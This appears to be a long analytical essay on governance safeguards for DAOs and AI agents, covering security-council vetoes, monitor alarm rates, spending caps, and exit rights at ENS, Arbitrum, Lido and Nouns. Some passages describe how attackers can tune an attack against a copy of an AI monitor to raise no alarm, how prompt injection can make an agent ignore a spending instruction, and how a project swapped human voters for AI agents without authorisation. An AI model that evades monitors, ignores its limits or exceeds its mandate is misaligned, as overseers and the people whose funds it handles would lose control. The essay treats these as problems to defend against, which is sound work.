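In ENS's timelock, the role that lets an address cancel transactions also lets it create them. To limit its council to cancelling, ENS gave the role to a small contract that can only cancel, and gave the council's signers control of that contract. Term Finance's depositor veto had no similar restriction.

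A wrongful cancellation is also easier to fix than a wrongful payment, because members can replace the council and then pass the proposal again, while the money may be impossible to recover. Cancelling an urgent repair can still do damage.

A council that can only cancel proposals can't stop a theft that doesn't involve one, so it could have done nothing about the Kelp money. ENS faced a version of this problem and gave its first council the extra power to disable compromised registration contracts. ENS described this as a "negative" power, like the veto, but set no expiry date for it, so it lasts until the DAO votes to remove it.

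### The dispute over the ENS veto

Even a narrow veto can be used in a political dispute. In June 2026, ENS Labs, the company that develops ENS, proposed giving control of most of the DAO's funds to a five-seat board at the ENS Foundation. Brantly Millegan, a member of the Security Council, called this treasury capture and planned to prepare a veto, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*. The proposal had not reached a binding vote, so the council had nothing to cancel yet.

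Nick Johnson, who controlled about half of all delegated votes, had said in advance that no council should include anyone who had promised to veto a proposal that didn't break the ENS constitution. He then blocked the council's renewal. Critics in the forum thread *Discussion* objected that the largest voter was now choosing the people meant to check large voters. Johnson later wrote the proposal that installed the new council and won a seat on it, but Alex Netto, whom The Defiant describes as one of the sharpest critics of the treasury plan, also won a seat.

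The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an attack. The first draft of the new mandate focused on how voters had obtained their tokens, for example through bribery or a flash loan. Alex Van de Sande, another ENS co-founder, argued that this draft might not cover someone who slowly bought enough tokens to take over. Another delegate warned that judging proposals by their effects would turn the council into a "shadow court" for unpopular proposals.

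Under the compromise in the final text, the ENS council can now cancel a proposal that sends a significant part of the treasury to an account that isn't accountable to the DAO, regardless of how the voters got their tokens. This closes Van de Sande's loophole, but council members have to decide within two days what "accountable" means.

### When the council doesn't answer

A council can fail to act because too many of its members are asleep, travelling or unwilling to sign. The table shows the probability that enough members would sign in time if each had the same independent chance of being reachable and willing.

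| Chance that each member signs in time | 4 of 8 (old ENS council) | 5 of 8 (new ENS council) | 9 of 12 (Arbitrum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| 60% | 82.6% | 59.4% | 22.5% |

Arbitrum's high threshold makes sense for a power that could do so much harm, but it depends on members almost always responding. Drills help because they show which members don't respond before there is an emergency.

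One inactive member can greatly reduce a council's chance of collecting enough signatures. avsa.eth's *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, the rejected plan to renew the ENS council, would have replaced a signer who was no longer active in the DAO. If each active member of the new council had an 80% chance of signing, the council would collect five signatures 94% of the time with eight active members and 85% of the time with seven.

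That could decide whether an attack is worth trying. A participant in the ENS discussion estimated that tokens worth at most $20 million protected a treasury of $130 million. At those values, an attack pays unless the chance of stopping it is above about 85%. With one inactive member, the council's chance of stopping an attack would be close to that threshold even if it noticed every attack.

If the ENS council stays silent, a malicious proposal goes ahead after two days. Arbitrum's council needs nine of its twelve members to take emergency action or to remove or replace a member, so four unresponsive members are enough to block emergency action and their own removal. Token holders can remove a member, but only if at least 10% of votable tokens support removal or abstain and five-sixths of the votes cast are in favour. Otherwise they have to wait for the next election. Both the removal vote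 and the election depend on the same token holders whose low turnout made the council necessary.

### Software that raises the alarm

A council cannot act until it learns that something is wrong. In August 2026, Binance's monitoring system flagged the proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury. Faridi adds that the DAO had set a low threshold for submitting proposals. The warning came with fewer than 48 hours left, less than the full ENS timelock, so a council that received it would have had to check the proposal and collect signatures within that time.

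Binance's system detected a proposal that was still pending, while the monitor that raised the first public alert about the Term Finance attack identified only the attacker's completed transactions. A monitor that only detects transfers after they happen can help with an investigation or a freeze, but it can't support a veto.

A program can flag warning signs that take little judgement to spot, such as a proposal that would transfer most of a treasury or set a delay to zero. Disguised code like that used against Tornado Cash is harder to catch.

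Monitors can also stop operating. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that x23.ai, which used AI to summarise proposals and track delegates in 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025 because it couldn't find a sustainable business. A DAO that relies on outsiders such as Binance to raise the alarm may not notice when they stop watching.

### An AI voter tested on past proposals

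Some AI systems also recommend how to vote. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested one on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The system used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each proposal, it looked at the text, the forum discussion, the course of the vote, similar past proposals and market data, then chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth.

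Its choice matched the outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. But most outcomes were easy to predict, because the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. The results were much less impressive on other kinds of proposals.

| Kind of proposal | Number | AI matched the outcome | People matched the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
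| Yes or no, doesn't call for a change | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Several options, doesn't call for a change | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

The last column averages about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals. The 76.6% figure is an average across voters, so weighting by proposals instead shrinks the AI's lead from 16 percentage points to about four.

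On the 156 proposals where the winning option got no more than 60% of the voting power, the AI matched the outcome 54.2% of the time. On the yes-or-no proposals in that group, it matched 58.1% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

When Capponi and colleagues had the AI decide at the start of each vote, without the discussion or the tally, it still matched 91.7% of outcomes, so it wasn't simply copying the running vote count. But its training data may have included some of the results, since the votes were public.

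Matching past outcomes also doesn't show that the AI chose well. Among yes-or-no proposals that called for a change, token prices rose after 45.9% of those the AI supported and 45.7% of those the DAOs adopted. The test also counts a vote for a successful theft as correct, so an AI that joined the majority in approving the BonkDAO proposal would have been marked correct for a vote that a useful monitor would have opposed.

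Current models are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini and would probably do better on close votes. A better test of a monitor would mix known attacks with ordinary proposals and count the attacks it flagged and the false alarms it raised.

### AI votes in place of people

Event Horizon was a project to raise turnout at Arbitrum. According to *Lessons Learned*, the DAO gave it a grant to bring in human voters and delegated votes to it for a year. The target was 2,625 participants, but only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal. The team then turned to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal.

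Participation, measured in votes, had risen at least fivefold, but the number of people paying attention had not increased. The DAO had not authorised the change, and members formally challenged it. The delegation ended around September 2025 and was not renewed. *Lessons Learned* blames the lack of permission more than the use of AI, and recommends that future grants make human participation an explicit target.

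In this rare case, a renewal requirement stopped an automated system that had changed its role. The delegation ended by default, so members didn't have to gather enough votes to revoke it.

An AI delegate could still be useful to a token holder who would otherwise never vote, especially if it followed that person's stated preferences. But if thousands of holders used the same model, an attacker who found wording that fooled it could control all of their votes at once. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 academic papers for *Toward Web 4.0* and found no unified account of the security problems created when AI agents take part in running a blockchain.

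### A human panel for an economy of agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a standing council for AI agents that belong to different people and trade with one another. The agents write the rules for each job as smart contracts, software enforces them, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a human owner who bears the penalties for what the agent does.

A human "override panel" can freeze or unfreeze operations, impose sanctions and amend the system's constitution. It needs at least five members to decide, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody may judge a case in which they have an agent involved, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same kind in a row. Two-thirds of the panel can penalise a member by confiscating some of their deposit.

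This panel is closer to Arbitrum's council than to the one at ENS, because anyone who captured it could rewrite the rules. Ruan and Zhang argue that bribery would be irrational, since buying enough members would cost 67% to 80% of the value of the work at stake. But an attacker who could take the full value would still profit, so the argument also depends on the chance of getting caught. Ruan and Zhang add a watchdog to catch such attackers.

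Their design handles a lack of response better than ENS does. Software compares each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, using two independent scoring systems, and freezes the work if something looks wrong. If the panel never responds, the suspect work stays frozen. This default could also leave harmless work frozen, so an inattentive panel would still be a problem.

*AgentCity* describes a planned experiment with up to 1,000 agents, in which fixed rules replace the human panel. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), the override gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but the researchers generated the approvals at random. Such tests can show that a gate blocks requests when a person refuses permission, but not whether the person would refuse.

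### Using AI to watch AI

The main objection to automated monitors is that they still depend on human attention. Someone must check that the monitor works and respond to its alarms, and if the monitor is reliable, that person may stop doing either. The monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1%, but two copies of the same model might together miss nearly 10%. Ruan and Zhang recognise this risk and recommend using models from several providers.

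Even people and AI may tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

A monitor can direct people's limited attention to the actions most likely to need it. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags nine of the ten. Its usefulness to the overseer then depends on how many harmless actions it also flags.

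| Harmless actions flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 109 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 47% |

In the last case, the overseer reads 19 actions instead of 10,000, and almost half of the 19 deserve a veto. Harmful actions are no longer rare among those the overseer reads, so the overseer should also miss fewer of them.

If overseers missed harmful actions at the same rates as Evans and colleagues' radiologists (12% when targets were common and 30% when they were rare), they would stop about 79% of the harmful actions with the monitor that raised 19 alarms (90% × 88%). With 509 alarms, they would stop about 63% (90% × 70%), which could be worse than reading every action. But few overseers would read every action, because it would take more than 55 hours at 20 seconds each.

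Filtering looks better on these figures as long as false alarms are rare. The figures also hold only if attackers don't adapt to the monitor. An attacker who can test attacks against a copy of the monitor will choose one that raises no alarm, so the overseer will never see it. If people also checked a small random sample of unflagged actions, they might find out what the monitor misses, though a single well-disguised attack would probably still get through.

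Answering an alarm is easier than keeping watch, because the person knows where to look and that someone expects a reply. One named person should be on duty so that council members don't wait for each other, and a deputy should get the alarm if that person doesn't answer within an hour. The monitor should also hold the flagged action until someone replies, since an unanswered alarm would otherwise have the same effect as approval.

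## Limits that hold when nobody acts, and the right to leave

A spending cap, unlike an alarm, limits the damage even if nobody responds. Suppose a hardware shop has an AI agent that orders stock, and the shop's bank caps the agent's spending at $10,000 a day. The owner checks the account once a month. If the agent starts paying a fraudulent supplier, the shop can lose about $300,000 before the owner looks.

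worst loss = cap per period × number of periods between checks

| Daily cap | Checked daily | Checked weekly | Checked monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $300,000 |
| $2,500 | $2,500 | $17,500 | $75,000 |
| $500 | $500 | $3,500 | $15,000 |

A $2,500 cap with monthly checks risks about as much as a $10,000 cap with weekly ones. But a lower cap holds up large orders, and checking takes time. Let L be the daily cap, T the number of days between checks, c the cost of a check and λ the number of times a year the agent goes wrong. If a faulty agent always spends up to the cap, then

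yearly cost = 365c/T + λLT/2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the expected loss over the half-interval that remains on average. The total is lowest when

T = √(730c/(λL))

If a check costs $50 and the agent goes wrong once in ten years, an owner with a $10,000 cap should check about every six days, at a total cost of about $6,000 a year. With a $2,500 cap, checking every twelve days is enough, and the total cost falls to about $3,000. The lower cap is worth having unless it costs the shop more than $3,000 a year in delayed orders.

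These figures assume that the owner recognises the fraud at the first check. If the owner recognised it at only 13.6% of checks, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the fraud would last until the seventh monthly check on average, and the loss would be about $2.2 million. An account with a fixed budget of $50,000 that doesn't refill can't lose more than that, however long the owner fails to notice.

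Attackers took $21.2 million from BonkDAO in one transfer. If a cap had limited treasury payments to 1% a week, the first payment would have been about $212,000, less than the roughly $300,000 the attackers stood to lose by reselling their voting tokens. To collect more, they would have had to hold the tokens for another week while members found out about the attack.

The length of time a spending limit covers also matters. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review* reports that Cardano's treasury made its largest single payment, 120 million ada (Cardano's currency), in August 2026. The payment used nearly three-quarters of what was then left under a limit that runs until mid-2027, leaving 42.6 million ada.

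### Harm that a cap doesn't count

A spending cap limits the money leaving an account, but that amount may have little to do with the harm. An agent with a $25,000 cap could have bought the votes that gave Neutron's attacker control of about $9.4 million. A cap also doesn't account for what the agent gets in return, so an agent could swap $9,000 of ether for a worthless token every day without exceeding a $10,000 limit.

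Some harm involves no payment. If an agent emails a client's medical records to the wrong person, stopping it the next morning doesn't undo the disclosure.

Limits on the number of actions cover part of this gap. The staking service Lido can order the shutdown of validators, the computers that help run Ethereum and hold Lido customers' ether. A proposal on Goverland describes a quota for these orders that grows gradually and shrinks with each use. If the quota were capped at 200 shutdowns and grew by 20 an hour, an attacker could shut down at most 680 validators in the first day (200 + 20 × 24).

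This works for validators because losing a few is tolerable, but not for an action that does unacceptable damage the first time, such as deleting a company's only backup. The only safe limit on such an action is zero, which means the agent shouldn't have the power to take it.

### Limits in AI agents' wallets

Caps are especially useful on blockchains because the key to a basic account doesn't restrict a program to certain functions. Algithami contrasts blockchain payments with ordinary web services, where a program's access is usually restricted in this way and a mistake often does little damage.

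Newer standards such as ERC-4337 replace the basic account with a programmable one, which can apply its own rules before it pays. The owner can then give an agent a key that works only within those rules. By 2025, developers could use a version called Spend Permissions from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The owner chooses who may spend, which token, how much per period and when the permission ends. A smart contract rejects anything above the allowance. In February 2026, Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, which let owners cap an agent's spending per session and per transaction.

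The details of a spending limit can weaken it. If a daily allowance resets at midnight, an agent can spend two days' worth within a few minutes. If a company runs twenty agents, each with a daily cap of $10,000, it can lose $200,000 a day, so it also needs a cap on the account that funds them all. An Ethereum account can also authorise another address to withdraw its tokens later, and a rule that counts only outgoing payments would miss that authorisation.

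Where a rule is enforced matters more than its wording. If an agent is only instructed not to spend over $10,000, a prompt injection may cause it to ignore the instruction. A contract or payment service that the agent can't alter will block a larger payment regardless of what the agent has read. Algithami also proposes a standard record of how each policy was applied to a transaction, so that an owner could later check whether the limits had worked.

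### Keeping limits out of reach

A cap limits how much an agent can do, and a scope restriction limits what kinds of things it can do. The shop's agent might be able to pay only 15 approved suppliers. A thief who took over the agent could then make it order too many nails, but couldn't collect the money without also controlling a supplier.

Lido combined both kinds of limit when it introduced a new type of staking vault in December 2025. People who stake ether through Lido receive a token called stETH, which they can redeem for ether. According to *Lido V3*, the first phase allowed only approved operators and capped the total stETH the new vaults could create at about 300,000. These limits restricted how much damage an undiscovered flaw could do, even if nobody was watching.

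Either kind of limit fails if the system it restrains can remove it, as the attacker removed the delay at Term Finance. A cap at BonkDAO would also have failed if the same vote could have lifted it. The safest limit is one that nobody can change, although that also prevents anyone from repairing it.

Lido ran into this problem soon after it launched dual governance, a system that lets stETH holders delay decisions and leave. In July 2025 an anonymous researcher found that a function meant to extend the exit process once could be called repeatedly. *[Security Disclosure] DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)* explains that an attacker could have used it to keep departing holders from collecting their ether.

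Nobody exploited the flaw. Lido couldn't edit the contracts, so it had to write new ones, have them audited, vote to connect them and disable the old ones, according to *Dual Governance Security Upgrade Plan*. The replacement took effect in September, about two months after the report of the flaw. It had to go through dual governance itself, so stETH holders could have delayed a change to the mechanism that protects them.

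In the meantime, Lido relied on an Emergency Committee, which was ready to take control if holders locked up enough stETH to start a delay. Four of its seven members can start emergency mode, and five can disable dual governance altogether. Their power was due to expire in June 2026, but a post in *LIP-28 Dual Governance* proposed extending it for a year, partly because AI tools were finding more flaws in financial software. The protection against LDO voters therefore depends on the committee not misusing a power meant for repairing that protection.

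An owner of an AI agent can regain some flexibility by using limits that can be tightened immediately but loosened only after a delay. For example, the shop's bank could lower the cap as soon as the owner asks, but wait three days and notify a second person before raising it. The agent should have no part in either request. A sudden large order would still have to wait, and an owner who often needs exceptions will be tempted to set the cap too high.

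### Taking a share and leaving

Some DAOs let members who dislike a decision take their money out before it takes effect. Moloch DAO, which began funding Ethereum projects in 2019, made this a basic right and called it "ragequit". Each proposal had a seven-day grace period after the vote, during which a member who hadn't voted for it could exchange their shares for the same fraction of the treasury. Members who had voted yes had to stay until the proposal was settled.

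The exit right protects members who notice a bad proposal by shifting their losses to those who don't. Suppose 100 members each have a $10,000 share of a $1 million treasury, and a proposal would give away $200,000. If nobody leaves, each member loses $2,000. If 60 members leave first, they take their $600,000 and lose nothing, while the other 40 bear the whole loss, which is $5,000 each.

Moloch's original contract limited this effect. A proposal failed if departures left less than a third of the shares that had existed when people voted for it. In the example, the payment would fail if 70 members left but not if 60 did.

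The largest test of a similar right was at Nouns, a DAO that auctions one digital artwork a day and gives each owner a vote on how to use the proceeds. In 2023 it adopted a rule that owners of 20% of the artworks could break away with their share of the treasury. Others then had seven days to join them. According to CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (2023), the treasury held 30,620 ether, worth about $50 million, and the departing group was due to take 7,598 ether on 9 September.

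Owners of more than half of the artworks had left Nouns DAO with over $27 million by the time the split took effect on 15 September, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*. A longtime participant had expected 30% to 40% of the treasury to go. The new DAO's treasury then fell from 16,750 to 7,700 ether in three days as owners cashed out. Less than 1,000 ether eventually remained, and owners of another 62 artworks were leaving in a second split, Blockworks reported in *Nouns DAO is forking again*.

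A few people accounted for much of this exit, so it was not a revolt by half the members. The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork* reports that five people redeemed 152 artworks. A member who stayed told the site that two-thirds of the original holders had stayed too. Some who left were traders who had bought artworks for less than each one's share of the treasury to redeem them at a profit.

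CoinDesk found that the traders' purchases also pushed the price of a Noun close to its share of the treasury for the first time since the previous December. At Digix, where all the governance tokens together were worth less than half as much as the treasury, a right to redeem them would have given traders a reason to bid up their price, and an attacker would then have had to pay more for votes.

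People who ignored the split didn't lose money from the departures. A few hours before the deadline, The Metaversalist, a newsletter, counted 464 of the 846 artworks leaving, with about 13,500 ether staying behind. That was about 35 ether for each remaining artwork, almost exactly what the departing owners took for each of theirs. But the owners who organised the split were critics of the DAO's spending, so those who stayed lost some of the people most likely to oppose a bad payment.

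### How stakers can hold up a vote at Lido

Lido's exit problem is harder because its customers, the stETH holders, can't always leave quickly. Their ether is put at risk by changes that LDO holders vote on. When many people want to stop staking at once, Ethereum makes them queue, and Lido's *Dual Governance 101* says the wait can last weeks or months. A fixed delay of a few days could end while they were still in line.

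Under dual governance, the delay therefore grows as holders lock more stETH in a contract to protest. Lido's *Governance Stack* lists the current thresholds.

| Share of all stETH locked in protest | What happens to an approved proposal |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | It can take effect after three days plus another 24 hours |
| 1% to 10% | It waits between 5 and 45 days |
| More than 10% | It waits until the protesters have left |

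Between the two thresholds, the delay rises in a straight line. If R is the percentage of stETH in protest,

delay in days = 5 + 40 × (R − 1)/9

A protest by 4% of stETH would therefore hold up a proposal for about 18 days. LDO holders can use the time to cancel the proposal, and protesters can then take their stETH back. If at least 10% is still locked when the longest delay ends, Lido pays the protesters out and freezes all proposals covered by the system until it has finished. Spending from the DAO's treasury isn't covered.

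After a forced exit, protesters must wait another 60 to 180 days for their ether, which discourages people from halting Lido repeatedly. People who withdraw in the ordinary way don't face this extra wait, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*. This creates a volunteer's dilemma, because each holder would rather leave quietly while others protest, but a protest needs far more than one volunteer.

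Lido's analysts point out in *Dual Governance* that people who spot a malicious proposal early will probably withdraw, which can weaken the protest by leaving less stETH available to reach the 1% threshold. Lido held about $33 billion when Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software mathematically, reviewed the design, so reaching 1% would have taken about $330 million. If the protest falls short, the proposal can take effect while its opponents are still queuing to withdraw.

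Two research teams tested the thresholds before the launch. CollectifDAO simulated holders who reacted at different speeds and found that protests were much less likely to succeed when the first threshold was above 1.5%. 20squares used game theory and concluded that the system mostly works against obviously malicious proposals but may not work when a proposal's effects are unclear. It recommended a lower first threshold and a longer minimum delay, but Lido kept the original values. Lido DAO's *LIP-28* says the system held up well under stress, "provided stETH holders act within the defined timelines".

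That condition is hard to meet. People who keep stETH on an exchange must move it to their own wallet before they can protest, and those who have deposited it in lending services must withdraw it first. LDO holders with only 5.35% of the supply approved the launch of the safeguard itself.

There is no public record of a protest reaching even 1% since dual governance started in mid-2025. *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report*, Lido's review of its year, lists the launch as an achievement and describes what holders could do with it. At least two later changes, the repair of the exit flaw and the new vaults, passed through the system and took effect. Lido argues that the system reduces risk even if it is never triggered, because an attacker knows that holders could escape. That may be true, but the record would look the same if nobody had tried an attack or if holders weren't paying attention.

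### Whether leaving makes up for not watching

Exit rights require less of people than a veto does. A Moloch member could leave without persuading anyone else, and a Nouns owner could join a split that others had started. But both had to learn about the decision before the deadline.

Software could remove some of the need for holders to watch proposals. A holder might instruct a program to withdraw their funds whenever a proposal would change who controls the money. The program would react in seconds. But if thousands of holders used the same program, a false alarm could start a run, and people without it would be the last to withdraw.

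People affected by AI agents often can't leave. A job applicant rejected by an agent never chose it and can't apply to the same employer through a different one. Someone whose records an agent has leaked can close the account, but that doesn't undo the leak. Others, like some of the people who lost money at Term, may not know they have anything to leave.

Even the agent's owner may find it hard to stop using it. A company that has let an agent run its accounts for two years may no longer have staff who know how to do the work, and it could miss payroll if it switches the agent off. The right to leave is much more useful if the company keeps its own copies of the records and occasionally practises working without the agent.

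A default can also keep the old rules in place for people who do nothing. Uniswap releases each new version of its exchange as a separate set of contracts, and users who don't act stay with the old version, whose core rules the DAO's voters can't rewrite. A bank could treat an AI agent that manages savings similarly, by giving it new powers only over the accounts of customers who agree to them. Customers who never responded would keep the old limits, along with any flaws in the old version, until the bank persuaded them to move.
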